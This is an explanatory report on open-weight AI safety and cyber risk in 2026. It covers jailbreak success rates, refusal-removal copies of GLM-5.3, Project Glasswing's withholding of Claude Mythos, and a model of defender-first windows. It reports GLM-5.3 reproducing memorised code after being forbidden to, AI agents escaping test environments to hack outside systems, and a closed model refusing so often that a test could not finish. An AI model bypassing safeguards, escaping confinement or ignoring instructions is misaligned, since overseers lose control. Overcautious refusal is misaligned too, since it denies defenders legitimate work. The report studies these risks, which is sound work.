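Casper and colleagues set out 16 unsolved technical problems in making open models safer, which they arrange by stages in a model's life.

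| Stage | What researchers still need to find out |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data (3 problems) | Which harms filtering prevents, how to filter many languages and kinds of data, and whether dangerous abilities can arise from harmless text |
| Training (3) | How to make a model resist retraining, how to give it false beliefs about dangerous procedures without damaging the rest, and how to stop it from using dangerous information it looks up |
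| Testing modified models (4) | How to standardise the tests, which modifications to try, how to find the worst ones efficiently, and how to test thousands of models |
| Releasing in stages (3) | How to keep part of a model on the developer's servers securely, how to do so without making it slow, and whether encryption or special hardware could help |
| Tracking models after release (3) | How to mark a model permanently, how to trace which model it came from, and how to prove what training it received |

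Some of these problems are much further from a solution than others. Existing methods for running a model in encrypted form can handle tens of millions of parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. The hidden marks that researchers have used to identify models can disappear after ordinary changes, such as fine-tuning or storing the weights with fewer digits. If a developer keeps a small part of a model on its own servers, an attacker may be able to reconstruct that part. Withholding part of a model would also serve only as a stage before full release, since a model with a part missing isn't open-weight.

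Testing modified models seems the most practical place to start, because OpenAI has already shown how a developer can do it. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded language models released in 2025, and only the report for OpenAI's gpt-oss described tests in which the developer had tried to modify the model for harm. Six reports mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, though only one gave the subject its own section. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages. Developers may have done more than they reported, but they have little commercial reason to do this work, since customers rarely choose a model because it is hard to misuse.

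### A model that refused nothing

In 2026 the non-profit SaferAI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with its original safeguards in place. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could be used for good or harm. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking test. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, although it had worked with Concordia AI on a general framework for open models.

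CAISI (2026) was less severe, calling GLM-5.2's safeguards "mixed", but also found that they let the model help develop ways of exploiting software flaws. The safeguards on the next version, GLM-5.3, were not much better. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts.

A model that never refuses a request may still fail to complete it. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 had comparable technical skill to closed models on short tasks but completed none of a set of long attacks, on which three closed models did better. Opus 4.7's refusals may also block defenders who need to test their own organisation's network. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues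 that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital needs longer to adapt.

Closed models have weak safeguards too. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI, a non-profit that also took part in the Waterloo tests, found hundreds of ways to get almost any request past the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the developers of closed models can fix such weaknesses for all users at once.

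### What terrorists have done with AI

Hadley runs Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies how extremists use technology. In July 2026 it published a test of 27 models, 23 of them open, based on almost 2,500 answers to requests for help with terrorism. It asked each question once and didn't try to persuade models that refused.

The testers judged about a third of the answers more useful than an ordinary web search. Models complied with 17 per cent of requests that stated a harmful purpose, but 42 per cent of the same requests when the user claimed to be a researcher. They refused about 80 per cent of questions about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about matters such as avoiding detection, which take up more of a terrorist group's time. In 15 per cent of all answers, the model warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it.

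The safest models included Anthropic's closed Claude and the open Falcon3 from Abu Dhabi, so a developer can train an open model to refuse well. But two open models that outsiders had modified complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. Hadley regards all these figures as minimums, because models would comply more often with persistent users. That is fair for compliance rates, but it is less clear how much the answers would help a real attacker, since nobody tried to carry out the instructions.

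There is much less evidence that terrorists use modified open models. The Counter Extremism Project, which monitors extremists, found someone in a pro-Islamic State chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. The claim is unverified, and NPR describes the evidence in general as anecdotal. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave practical assistance, with over 70 deaths in total. Hadley doesn't say that any of these cases involved an open model, or that the deaths would not have happened without AI. People have also used ordinary chatbots to plan mass violence.

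The small number of known cases is only weak reassurance. A company can search its records for users who ask its model about bombs, but if someone runs a model at home, investigators may learn of it only when they seize the computer.

Other terrorism researchers doubt that generative AI will change much. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argued in 2026 that it makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that terrorists have historically preferred tools that are cheap, simple and easy to get. Hadley agrees with most of this but draws the opposite conclusion, because a modified model on a private computer has all three qualities and there is no account to close. His argument works well for small models, but the strongest ones need expensive servers, so an isolated extremist would probably have to rely on someone else to run them. Hadley fears that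 a service in a permissive country would do this, offering a modified frontier model to anyone with an account.

Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at the University of Nebraska, worries more about models encouraging violence than about the instructions they give. He has seen modified models respond enthusiastically to bomb plans, which might push a lonely person closer to an attack. Comparing a model's answers with web search results doesn't measure this effect.

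Modified models also have legitimate users, including police who simulate attacks and researchers who study malicious software. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular program for removing models' refusals, told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. His argument is close to Howard's, and he sees the failure of safeguards as a benefit.

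### Whom safeguards stop

In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper argues that technical methods can meaningfully reduce the risks of open models. Their effect depends on who is trying to get past them. Refusals stop people who ask a harmful question on impulse or don't know that modified copies exist, but they barely slow down anyone willing to spend an evening looking for one. Hugging Face could remove more of these copies, but Weidmann says he is preparing for that by making sure his program stays available elsewhere.

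Filtering would stop more people. O'Brien and colleagues think that gathering good enough material to reverse it might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help, which is too much for most individuals. That is a small expense for the attacker OpenAI imagined, who has over a million dollars for computing alone. If that attacker published the retrained model, others could use it without paying to retrain their own. Filtering doesn't work well for hacking, and developers have no comparable safeguard there.

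For the largest models, the companies that rent out computing power may be better placed to prevent misuse than any safeguard in the weights. Hadley wants these companies to check customers who run modified models at scale. Otherwise, a developer of open weights has to assume that capable attackers will use the model without its safeguards, and decide on that basis whether to publish it. Hadley proposes that developers try to remove their own safeguards before release and publish what they find. If they succeed and the model is highly capable, he thinks it may be right to limit the release or not release the model at all.

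## 2026: Claude Mythos is withheld to give defenders time

Three months before Hadley gave this advice about open weights, Anthropic held back a closed model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that the company said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic did not plan to offer it to the public, and instead gave selected organisations access so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything comparable.

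Such a head start, called a defender-first window, gives selected defenders a capability before it is generally available. Toner had proposed using the months before a capability spreads to strengthen defences, and Glasswing was an attempt to do so on a large scale.

### From finding flaws to exploiting them

A flaw in a program is dangerous only if somebody can turn it into an exploit, a working method of attack. Earlier models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test using flaws in Firefox that its makers had already fixed. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

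To look for unknown flaws, the researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a mistake might be, and ran the program to check. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than 20,000 dollars and found several dozen problems, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

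Anthropic engineers without formal security training also asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had one the next morning. Critics of open release most fear this kind of help to non-experts, though the evidence is anecdotal and engineers at an AI company are not typical novices. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. The skill came with general improvements in programming and reasoning, so other developers can expect the same result as their models get better at programming.

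Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. Mythos was also the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that it could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

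The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and called the project "a fantastic PR move". He may be right about finding flaws, since Anthropic itself says that many publicly available models find large numbers of them. The evidence for Mythos is stronger on the next step, developing exploits. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, gathered about fifteen benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in this ability. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, give it as one of the main reasons for the limited release.

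### Who got the model and who had to wait

Anthropic started with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorgan Chase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to 100 million dollars' worth of free use and gave 4 million dollars to groups that look after open-source software. The partners and other organisations with access all used the model through hosted services, so Anthropic could cut off any that misused it. Meta couldn't do this after LLaMA leaked.

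Starting with the largest suppliers makes sense because a fix to Windows or Linux can protect everyone who installs it. But a bank or a power company also runs its own software, which no supplier will check.

CISA, the US agency that helps to protect banks and power plants from hackers, did not have the model in April, although some other government agencies did, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Defense One (2026) reported in June that CISA still lacked access but was about to get it. S&P Global noted that JPMorgan Chase was the only bank in the first group, and a senior US Federal Reserve official said that banks of all sizes were worried about access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported on 16 April that British banks would be next. The European Commission was still waiting for access on 28 April, according to ActuIA's *Claude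 Mythos* (2026).

Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. In October it moved the original members into a wider programme, in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access. For the first few months, though, a private company had decided whose systems would be checked first, through a process closed to the public. Howard had warned about this kind of power in 2023. If access is limited, somebody has to choose who gets it, and each additional user might misuse the model or have their account stolen. A government could make the same choice under published rules.

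### Ten thousand flaws, far fewer known repairs

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) gives few details of these, because publishing a flaw before users have installed the fix would help attackers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

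Anthropic was also scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and published fuller figures for those.

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical among those checked | 1,094 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
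| Repaired | 75 |

About 14 per cent of the 530 reported flaws therefore had a known repair. The 530 include some that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked. For flaws of every severity, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, puts the share at about 6 per cent, or 97 of 1,596. Neither figure shows how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws remained open, and the partners had not published that number.

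Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Many reports were recent, and maintainers customarily have 90 days before the details become public. Maintainers repaired some flaws without announcing it, so the company may have missed those repairs. The maintainers, often volunteers, were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to report more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average.

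Schneier thought there was "something fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. The company had published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its findings, which will let outsiders confirm later that it had those findings when it published them. That answers part of his objection, but in May outsiders could not check most of the 10,000 findings.

Meanwhile, customers of a separate Anthropic tool had repaired over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. They were working on their own code, so they didn't have to wait for a volunteer to repair it. The flaws may have been less serious, so the totals aren't directly comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that during these weeks defenders needed people to make repairs more than they needed a better model for finding flaws, and a head start protects few people if it mostly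 adds to the queue of unrepaired flaws.

### The warnings of April

Predictions of what would happen if such a model became widely available ranged from costly disruption to catastrophe. Anthropic wrote in April that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collected other statements from the same week. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained the model. Mowshowitz wrote that it "would be chaos" and expected attackers to have previously unknown exploits for essentially all software.

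Officials were alarmed too. The US Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called the heads of large banks to an emergency meeting. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said Anthropic might have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Reuters, as quoted by GARP, an association of risk managers.

Carlini and colleagues were more measured. They recalled that people had once worried about fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Attackers did use them, but fuzzers are now a standard tool for defenders. The researchers expected language models to favour defenders in the long run too, after a transition that "may be tumultuous". In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic expected many others to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. Attacks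 could then become much more frequent and less predictable.

Some of these claims are easier to check than others. It was almost certain that exploits would become cheaper, and people can at least try to count attacks, but nobody said how much damage would count as a disaster or chaos. Wiblin and Mowshowitz were also talking about a model with these abilities when almost none of the flaws had been repaired, so a comparable model that arrived after months of repairs would not directly test their claim. By late October, when such a model was available to download, Lambert thought some of the language had been exaggerated, but he was nervous about saying so.

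### Whom withholding delays

Glasswing was based on the assumption that withholding the model would delay attackers more than defenders. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) shows mathematically when this assumption fails. A spy agency or a rich criminal group may steal a withheld model, distil it, buy access through a middleman or find a foreign equivalent. A small hospital probably can't do any of these, so withholding may delay the hospital longer than the spy agency.

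Commey divides the people affected into capable adversaries, ordinary defenders, and opportunists who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get. While the model is withheld, adversaries obtain a good enough substitute at a constant rate S and defenders at a constant rate D. Because the rates are constant, the chance that someone still without a substitute gets one in the next week doesn't change over time. The chance of still lacking one after t years is e^(−St) for an adversary and e^(−Dt) for a defender.

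If the developer releases the model immediately, everybody has it, so an adversary's chance of having the capability at time t rises from 1 − e^(−St) to 1, an increase of e^(−St). Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which correspond to average waits of about 13 and 17 months. Commey assumes that opportunists can get the capability only through release.

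| Years after the decision | Added by release: capable adversaries | Ordinary defenders | Opportunists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62 points | 70 points | nearly 100 |
| 1 | 39 points | 50 points | nearly 100 |
| 2 | 15 points | 25 points | nearly 100 |
| 3 | 6 points | 12 points | nearly 100 |

On these numbers, release gives the most to opportunists. At every date it gives more to defenders than to capable adversaries, because the adversaries would more often have found a substitute anyway.

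The better policy depends on what each group does with the model. Suppose that over a year, giving it to all defenders would prevent 100 units of harm and giving it to all capable adversaries would cause 100. Release then prevents about 50 units and causes about 39, a net benefit of 11 before counting harm by opportunists. If opportunists would cause 5 units, release is still better by 6, but if they would cause 20, withholding is better by 9. Commey also subtracts a penalty for irreversible losses, which favours withholding further.

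Different rates can reverse the comparison. With S at 0.2 and D at 1.5, release adds 82 points to the adversaries' chances after a year and only 22 to the defenders'. Rates like these might arise if a programme admitted ordinary defenders quickly while thieves and distillers made little progress, so the case for withholding depends partly on how generous the developer is with access. The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence, and release can then help adversaries more even if they find substitutes faster. Withholding does not hinder an adversary that already has an equivalent, and in that case it delays only defenders and opportunists.

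### The odds that a head start works

Commey also calculates the chance that a defender-first window works. Selected defenders get the model immediately but are protected only once they deploy their repairs, which they do at a rate m. The developer releases the model to everyone at time w. The window works if the defenders are protected before that release and before capable adversaries have a substitute.

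The chance that defenders finish in a very short interval dt around time t is m·e^(−mt)·dt. The chance that adversaries still have nothing at that moment is e^(−St). Multiplying the two and adding up all the moments from 0 to w gives

m/(m + S) × (1 − e^(−(m + S)w)).

The first factor is the chance that the defenders finish first. The second is the chance that somebody, defender or adversary, finishes before the release date. If defenders need six months on average (m = 2), S is 0.95 and the window lasts half a year, the factors are 0.68 and 0.77, and their product gives the window about a 52 per cent chance of working. If many defenders work at the same rate, about 52 per cent of them on average will be protected in time.

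| Average time to deploy protection | Half-year window | One-year window | No public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months (m = 1) | 32% | 44% | 51% |
| 6 months (m = 2) | 52% | 64% | 68% |
| 3 months (m = 4) | 74% | 80% | 81% |

Doubling the length of the window raises the chance from 52 per cent to 64, while deploying protection twice as fast raises it to 74. Even an endless window can't help defenders who are slower than the adversaries. If defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months, as in Commey's example, a one-year window works 11 per cent of the time.

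This is why the unrepaired flaws counted in Glasswing's figures matter so much. Paying people to check, write and install repairs might do more good than a few extra months of secrecy. Anthropic also couldn't choose when the window would end. It planned to offer models of this class to the public eventually, once it had stronger safeguards, but another company could end the window earlier by publishing an equivalent model. Half a year was a realistic length for the window, because open models had recently been four to seven months behind on hacking skills.

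### What the model leaves out

Commey's calculations assume that the developer keeps its promises, that rates stay constant, and that a group either has an adequate substitute or doesn't. The basic version also assumes that selected defenders never leak anything, that every repair works, and that everyone can use a released model immediately, though in practice the largest open models need expensive hardware.

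The assumption that each group finds substitutes independently is harder to accept. If a Chinese company publishes a comparable AI model, adversaries, defenders and opportunists all get it the same day, yet opportunists are assumed to have no other route while the developer withholds its own. Within a year of such a publication, the "nearly 100" in the table could fall close to zero, and the main reason for withholding would largely disappear. This is the futility argument again, and its strength depends on how soon someone else publishes. If that takes several months, withholding still protects people from opportunists until then.

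Commey then compares four policies, counting both harm and benefits such as privacy and competition. He tries 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs.

| Policy | Where it tends to do best | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access only | Opportunists would do severe harm and adversaries find substitutes slowly | 18.3% |
| Defender-first window, then open weights | Opportunists would do considerable harm, but wide access helps defence | 31.3% |
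| Open weights with safeguards | Opportunists would do moderate harm | 43.6% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | Opportunists would do very little harm | 6.8% |

These shares depend on the range of values Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access is best in 7.7 per cent of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3 per cent with wider ones. His starting values narrowly favour a window of about 20 months followed by open release with safeguards, but he warns against treating that length as a recommendation. A window that long would also be hard to achieve if a rival could publish an equivalent within six months.

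The model is useful in practice for identifying what people would have to measure. Nobody has good estimates of how long adversaries and small defenders take to find substitutes, how quickly access leads to working protection, or how much harm opportunists would do. Without those estimates, anyone who claims that withholding buys time for defence, or that it only holds defenders back, is guessing at S, D and m.

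### Withholding a discovery

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI withheld a set of mathematical discoveries. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that the weaknesses had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods and the exact discovery dates secret.

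Post-quantum cryptography, designed to withstand future quantum computers, already offers a remedy. It uses different mathematics, and the weaknesses don't affect the new US standards for it. Both companies had planned to finish switching their own systems several years from now, but have moved that up to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft had already backed the government's call for everyone to switch faster.

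Anthropic had treated earlier results differently. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes two attacks that researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other was on a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Publication gave criminals nothing to exploit because neither attack endangered any system in use, whereas the December findings concern algorithms that people rely on now.

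Outsiders can't check the unpublished work, but Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the discovery was new and valid. The centre had heard of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). About 70 per cent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection.

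The rest will take longer. Britain still asks organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. The NSA (2026), the US agency responsible for protecting classified networks, warns that some equipment has cryptography built in and may need replacing. It also says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Switching will not protect messages they have already collected.

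Anthropic and OpenAI had to say enough to make people switch, which revealed to every rival laboratory that there was something to find. Bostrom's imaginary Szilard had a similar problem, since he couldn't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without hinting at the secret. The two companies are strengthening their own models' safeguards against requests for help with such attacks, but those safeguards don't apply to anyone else's models.

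Commey's formula gives a rough idea of what secrecy can achieve here. Nobody has planned a publication date, so only the race between defenders and adversaries matters. The chance that an organisation switches in time is m/(m + S), where m is the average time adversaries would need to make the same discovery and S is the average time the organisation would take to switch. If adversaries needed four years, a figure invented for this example, an organisation that takes six months would have an 89 per cent chance of switching in time, and one that takes four years would have a 50 per cent chance. Two companies separately found weaknesses of this kind while testing new models, which suggests that a third company with similar models might need less than four years.

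## August to November 2026: GLM-5.3 tests the warnings

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but delayed the release of its weights by two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai wanted time to strengthen the safeguards because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the meantime it gave selected security partners access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights at the end of August under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter or sell the model.

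Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview less than five months earlier to give defenders a head start, and had expected other developers to need 6 to 12 months to reach its level. By September a model at that level was widely available. In April prominent people had warned of disaster or chaos if this happened.

The release was therefore a natural test of those warnings, but an imperfect one, because there is no way to compare that autumn with the same autumn without GLM-5.3. Closed models also improved during those months, and defenders had already repaired some of the flaws that Mythos found.

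### Two weeks' notice

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as the reason for delaying an open release. The delay was a real change of practice, but it was very short. Under Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average. At best, Z.ai's partners could have repaired only the flaws they found on the first day before the release, and users would still have had to install the repairs.

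Z.ai had also added programs that screened risky requests and monitored the model's work, though these don't affect downloaded copies.

The company had reasons to advertise the model's hacking skill as well as to worry about it. Its Hong Kong-listed shares had risen more than 2,000 per cent between January and late June, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Z.ai's announcement called the model's cyber capabilities "emergent", which usually means that nobody trained for them directly, but Axios reports that the company had trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments.

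Reports disagree about the model's size. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion parameters, while eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) gives 700 billion. At one byte per parameter, the weights would fit on two to four data-centre chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. The weights are too large for a laptop, but a small company or a criminal gang could rent the chips.

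### What the evaluators measured

Four organisations published evaluations between mid-September and the end of October: CAISI, the US government's testing centre; Anthropic; the security company Irregular; and Japan's AI Safety Institute. All but Irregular reported results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code in web pages. The model writes attack code, and the test runs it to measure how much control the code gains. The top score of 16 means an attacker could run any program inside V8.

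| Evaluator and date | Test | GLM-5.3 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 17 September | ExploitBench, best of three attempts | About 9.8 out of 16 (61%) | Kimi K3: 32% |
| Anthropic, 29 September | ExploitBench, complete exploits in 410 attempts | 50 | Mythos Preview: 56 |
| Anthropic, 29 September | 100 tasks on other software, attempts that took full control of what the program did next | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6%; Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2: none |
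| Irregular, late October | 13 simulated attacks with many stages | 3 completed at least once | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 on a similar set |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, 30 October | ExploitBench, one attempt per task | 8.34 out of 16 (52%) | Opus 4.8: 5.22; GLM-5.2: 3.37 |

The figure for Kimi K3, previously among the strongest open models at hacking, comes from NIST, the standards agency that runs CAISI. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the leading American models. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives the details of Anthropic's tests. A difference of six exploits in 410 attempts could be due to chance.

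Anthropic also gave GLM-5.3 to a security expert for a day. With less than an hour of the expert's attention, the model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maker. This was a single trial with a skilled supervisor, so it doesn't show what a beginner could do.

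Several of the evaluators had something to gain from an alarming result. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, and evidence that GLM-5.3 is dangerous supports its decision to withhold Mythos. But admitting that a free model nearly equals one of its best is poor advertising for Anthropic. Irregular sells security testing, and its customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI sells nothing, but it belongs to a government that is competing with China. Japan's institute, which is part of a public agency, has the least obvious interest in an alarming result, and its findings broadly support Anthropic's. GLM-5.3 could run code of its choice in seven of the institute's 41 tasks, or 17 per cent. With so few tasks, that is consistent with Anthropic's 12 per cent.

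The Japanese evaluation almost reached the opposite conclusion. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a first run in which GLM-5.3 scored 0.61, well below the older GLM-5.2. The testers checked the records and found that the model had submitted no code for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. They corrected three settings in the software that connected the model to the test, and the score rose to 8.34. Four weeks earlier, the same institute had reported from tests of GLM-5.2 that the spread of advanced exploit skill to open models was limited. A less careful team might have published the first score as further reassurance and been wrong. An attacker whose first attempt fails also has every reason to keep adjusting the settings, and running all 41 tasks cost the institute only about 679 dollars.

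The institute also cautioned that it had tested V8 without the further barriers that surround it in a real browser. It added that the flaws were already public, so the model's training data may have included them.

Irregular examined that last possibility more directly in a separate test, which asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had deliberately put into open-source programs. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that code the model remembered contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions. This helps less with a flaw that the original programmers made by accident, because the remembered version contains it too. When the researchers forbade the model to reproduce code from memory, it repeatedly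 did so anyway. Irregular has seen closed models rely on remembered code as well, so such tests may overstate how well both open and closed models find flaws.

Irregular's simulated attacks are harder to pass from memory, because the model has to choose a route through a network and recover when something fails. GLM-5.2 had completed none of an earlier set. Irregular saw closed models begin a similar improvement with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Open models may therefore be as much as eight months behind closed models on long attacks, twice CAISI's general estimate for hacking.

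GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks. In Anthropic's tests, the least effective of three techniques got past its safeguards 64 per cent of the time, and a copy whose refusals the researchers had removed complied every time. Removing the refusals cost about 4,400 dollars in computing, and other people published similar copies within days. The safeguard test ran no code, so it measured whether the model would help, not whether the attacks would have worked. Fasano and colleagues report that the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models, which Anthropic knows how to protect.

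### The patch gap

A repair to open-source software is public as soon as programmers add it to the shared code, but users receive it only with a later update. During the time in between, called the patch gap, anyone can read the repair, work out which flaw it removes, and attack people who still have the old version.

Attackers could always use a published security fix to work out an attack, but it used to take considerable skill and time. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment at the research group Epoch AI testing whether GLM-5.3 could do the work. Epoch gave the model only information that was public when each version of the Firefox browser came out. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from any visitor, even one who clicked on nothing. It succeeded against all six versions released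 between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

The low price excludes the cost of preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on its work with Firefox, including building a realistic offline test environment. The researchers wanted to imitate an unsophisticated attacker, but few such attackers could afford to spend that much on preparation. However, a criminal group that had prepared once could reuse the work each week or sell it.

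The six successes are also less independent than they look. Attacks on the most recent versions needed a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Later attacks of this kind should therefore be harder until someone finds a replacement flaw. Epoch also spent around 100,000 dollars on similar attempts against Google's Chrome, but they failed. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a better model might succeed. They also make no claim about whether open models favour attackers or defenders overall.

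No provider of GLM-5.3, including Z.ai, refused Epoch's requests or blocked the work. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, which a real attacker could also do.

Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week. For a rough estimate of how much that helps, suppose that each repair becomes public at a random moment between two updates, that it reaches everyone with the next one, and that an attacker needs two days to build an exploit. With an update every four weeks, users are exposed for 12 days on average. With weekly updates that falls to about 1.8 days, and with daily updates to zero. If the attacker needs only 12 hours, weekly updates leave users exposed for three days on average. These figures are too low, because repairs often wait in test versions for longer than one update and many people put off installing them.

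Epoch recommends that developers also keep repairs private until they are ready to release them. That is difficult for open-source projects whose volunteers work in public. Secrecy does not protect closed software indefinitely either. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out what a repair changed from a finished Windows update.

The patch gap also creates a problem for programmes such as Glasswing, in which defenders use AI to find and repair hundreds of flaws. Attackers can use every published repair to work out where to look on machines that haven't installed it, and machines in a power station may go without it for years.

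### The October disclosures and hacks

In late October people online began to speak of "Black October" after a rush of disclosures of critical flaws. These included one known as PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a service for storing and sharing code. On 29 October news broke that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had paused withdrawals and that hackers were suspected of stealing billions. Lambert, who writes about open models, also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the specialists companies call in after a break-in were under strain.

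Disclosures are a different kind of evidence from hacks, because a disclosure means that someone found a flaw and reported it, which is often a success for defenders. Part of the October wave may have come from the defensive work. Flaws are customarily published 90 days after they are reported, so one that Glasswing's members reported in July could have become public in October.

The hacks are more worrying, but nobody has shown that GLM-5.3 caused them. Lambert does not link the Binance theft to any particular model, and he notes that hackers have been stealing from cryptocurrency companies for years. Blanco found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. Lambert also argues that public reports linked most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models rather than open ones. This may only be because users of closed models are easier to monitor, since Z.ai can't monitor downloaded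 copies of GLM-5.3.

There are some signs that criminals use open models in general. The Japanese institute mentions reports of attackers who installed open-weight models on cloud computers they had broken into. But closed models caused trouble too. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that in the weeks before GLM-5.3 appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic revealed cases in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked outside systems.

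### What defenders got from GLM-5.3

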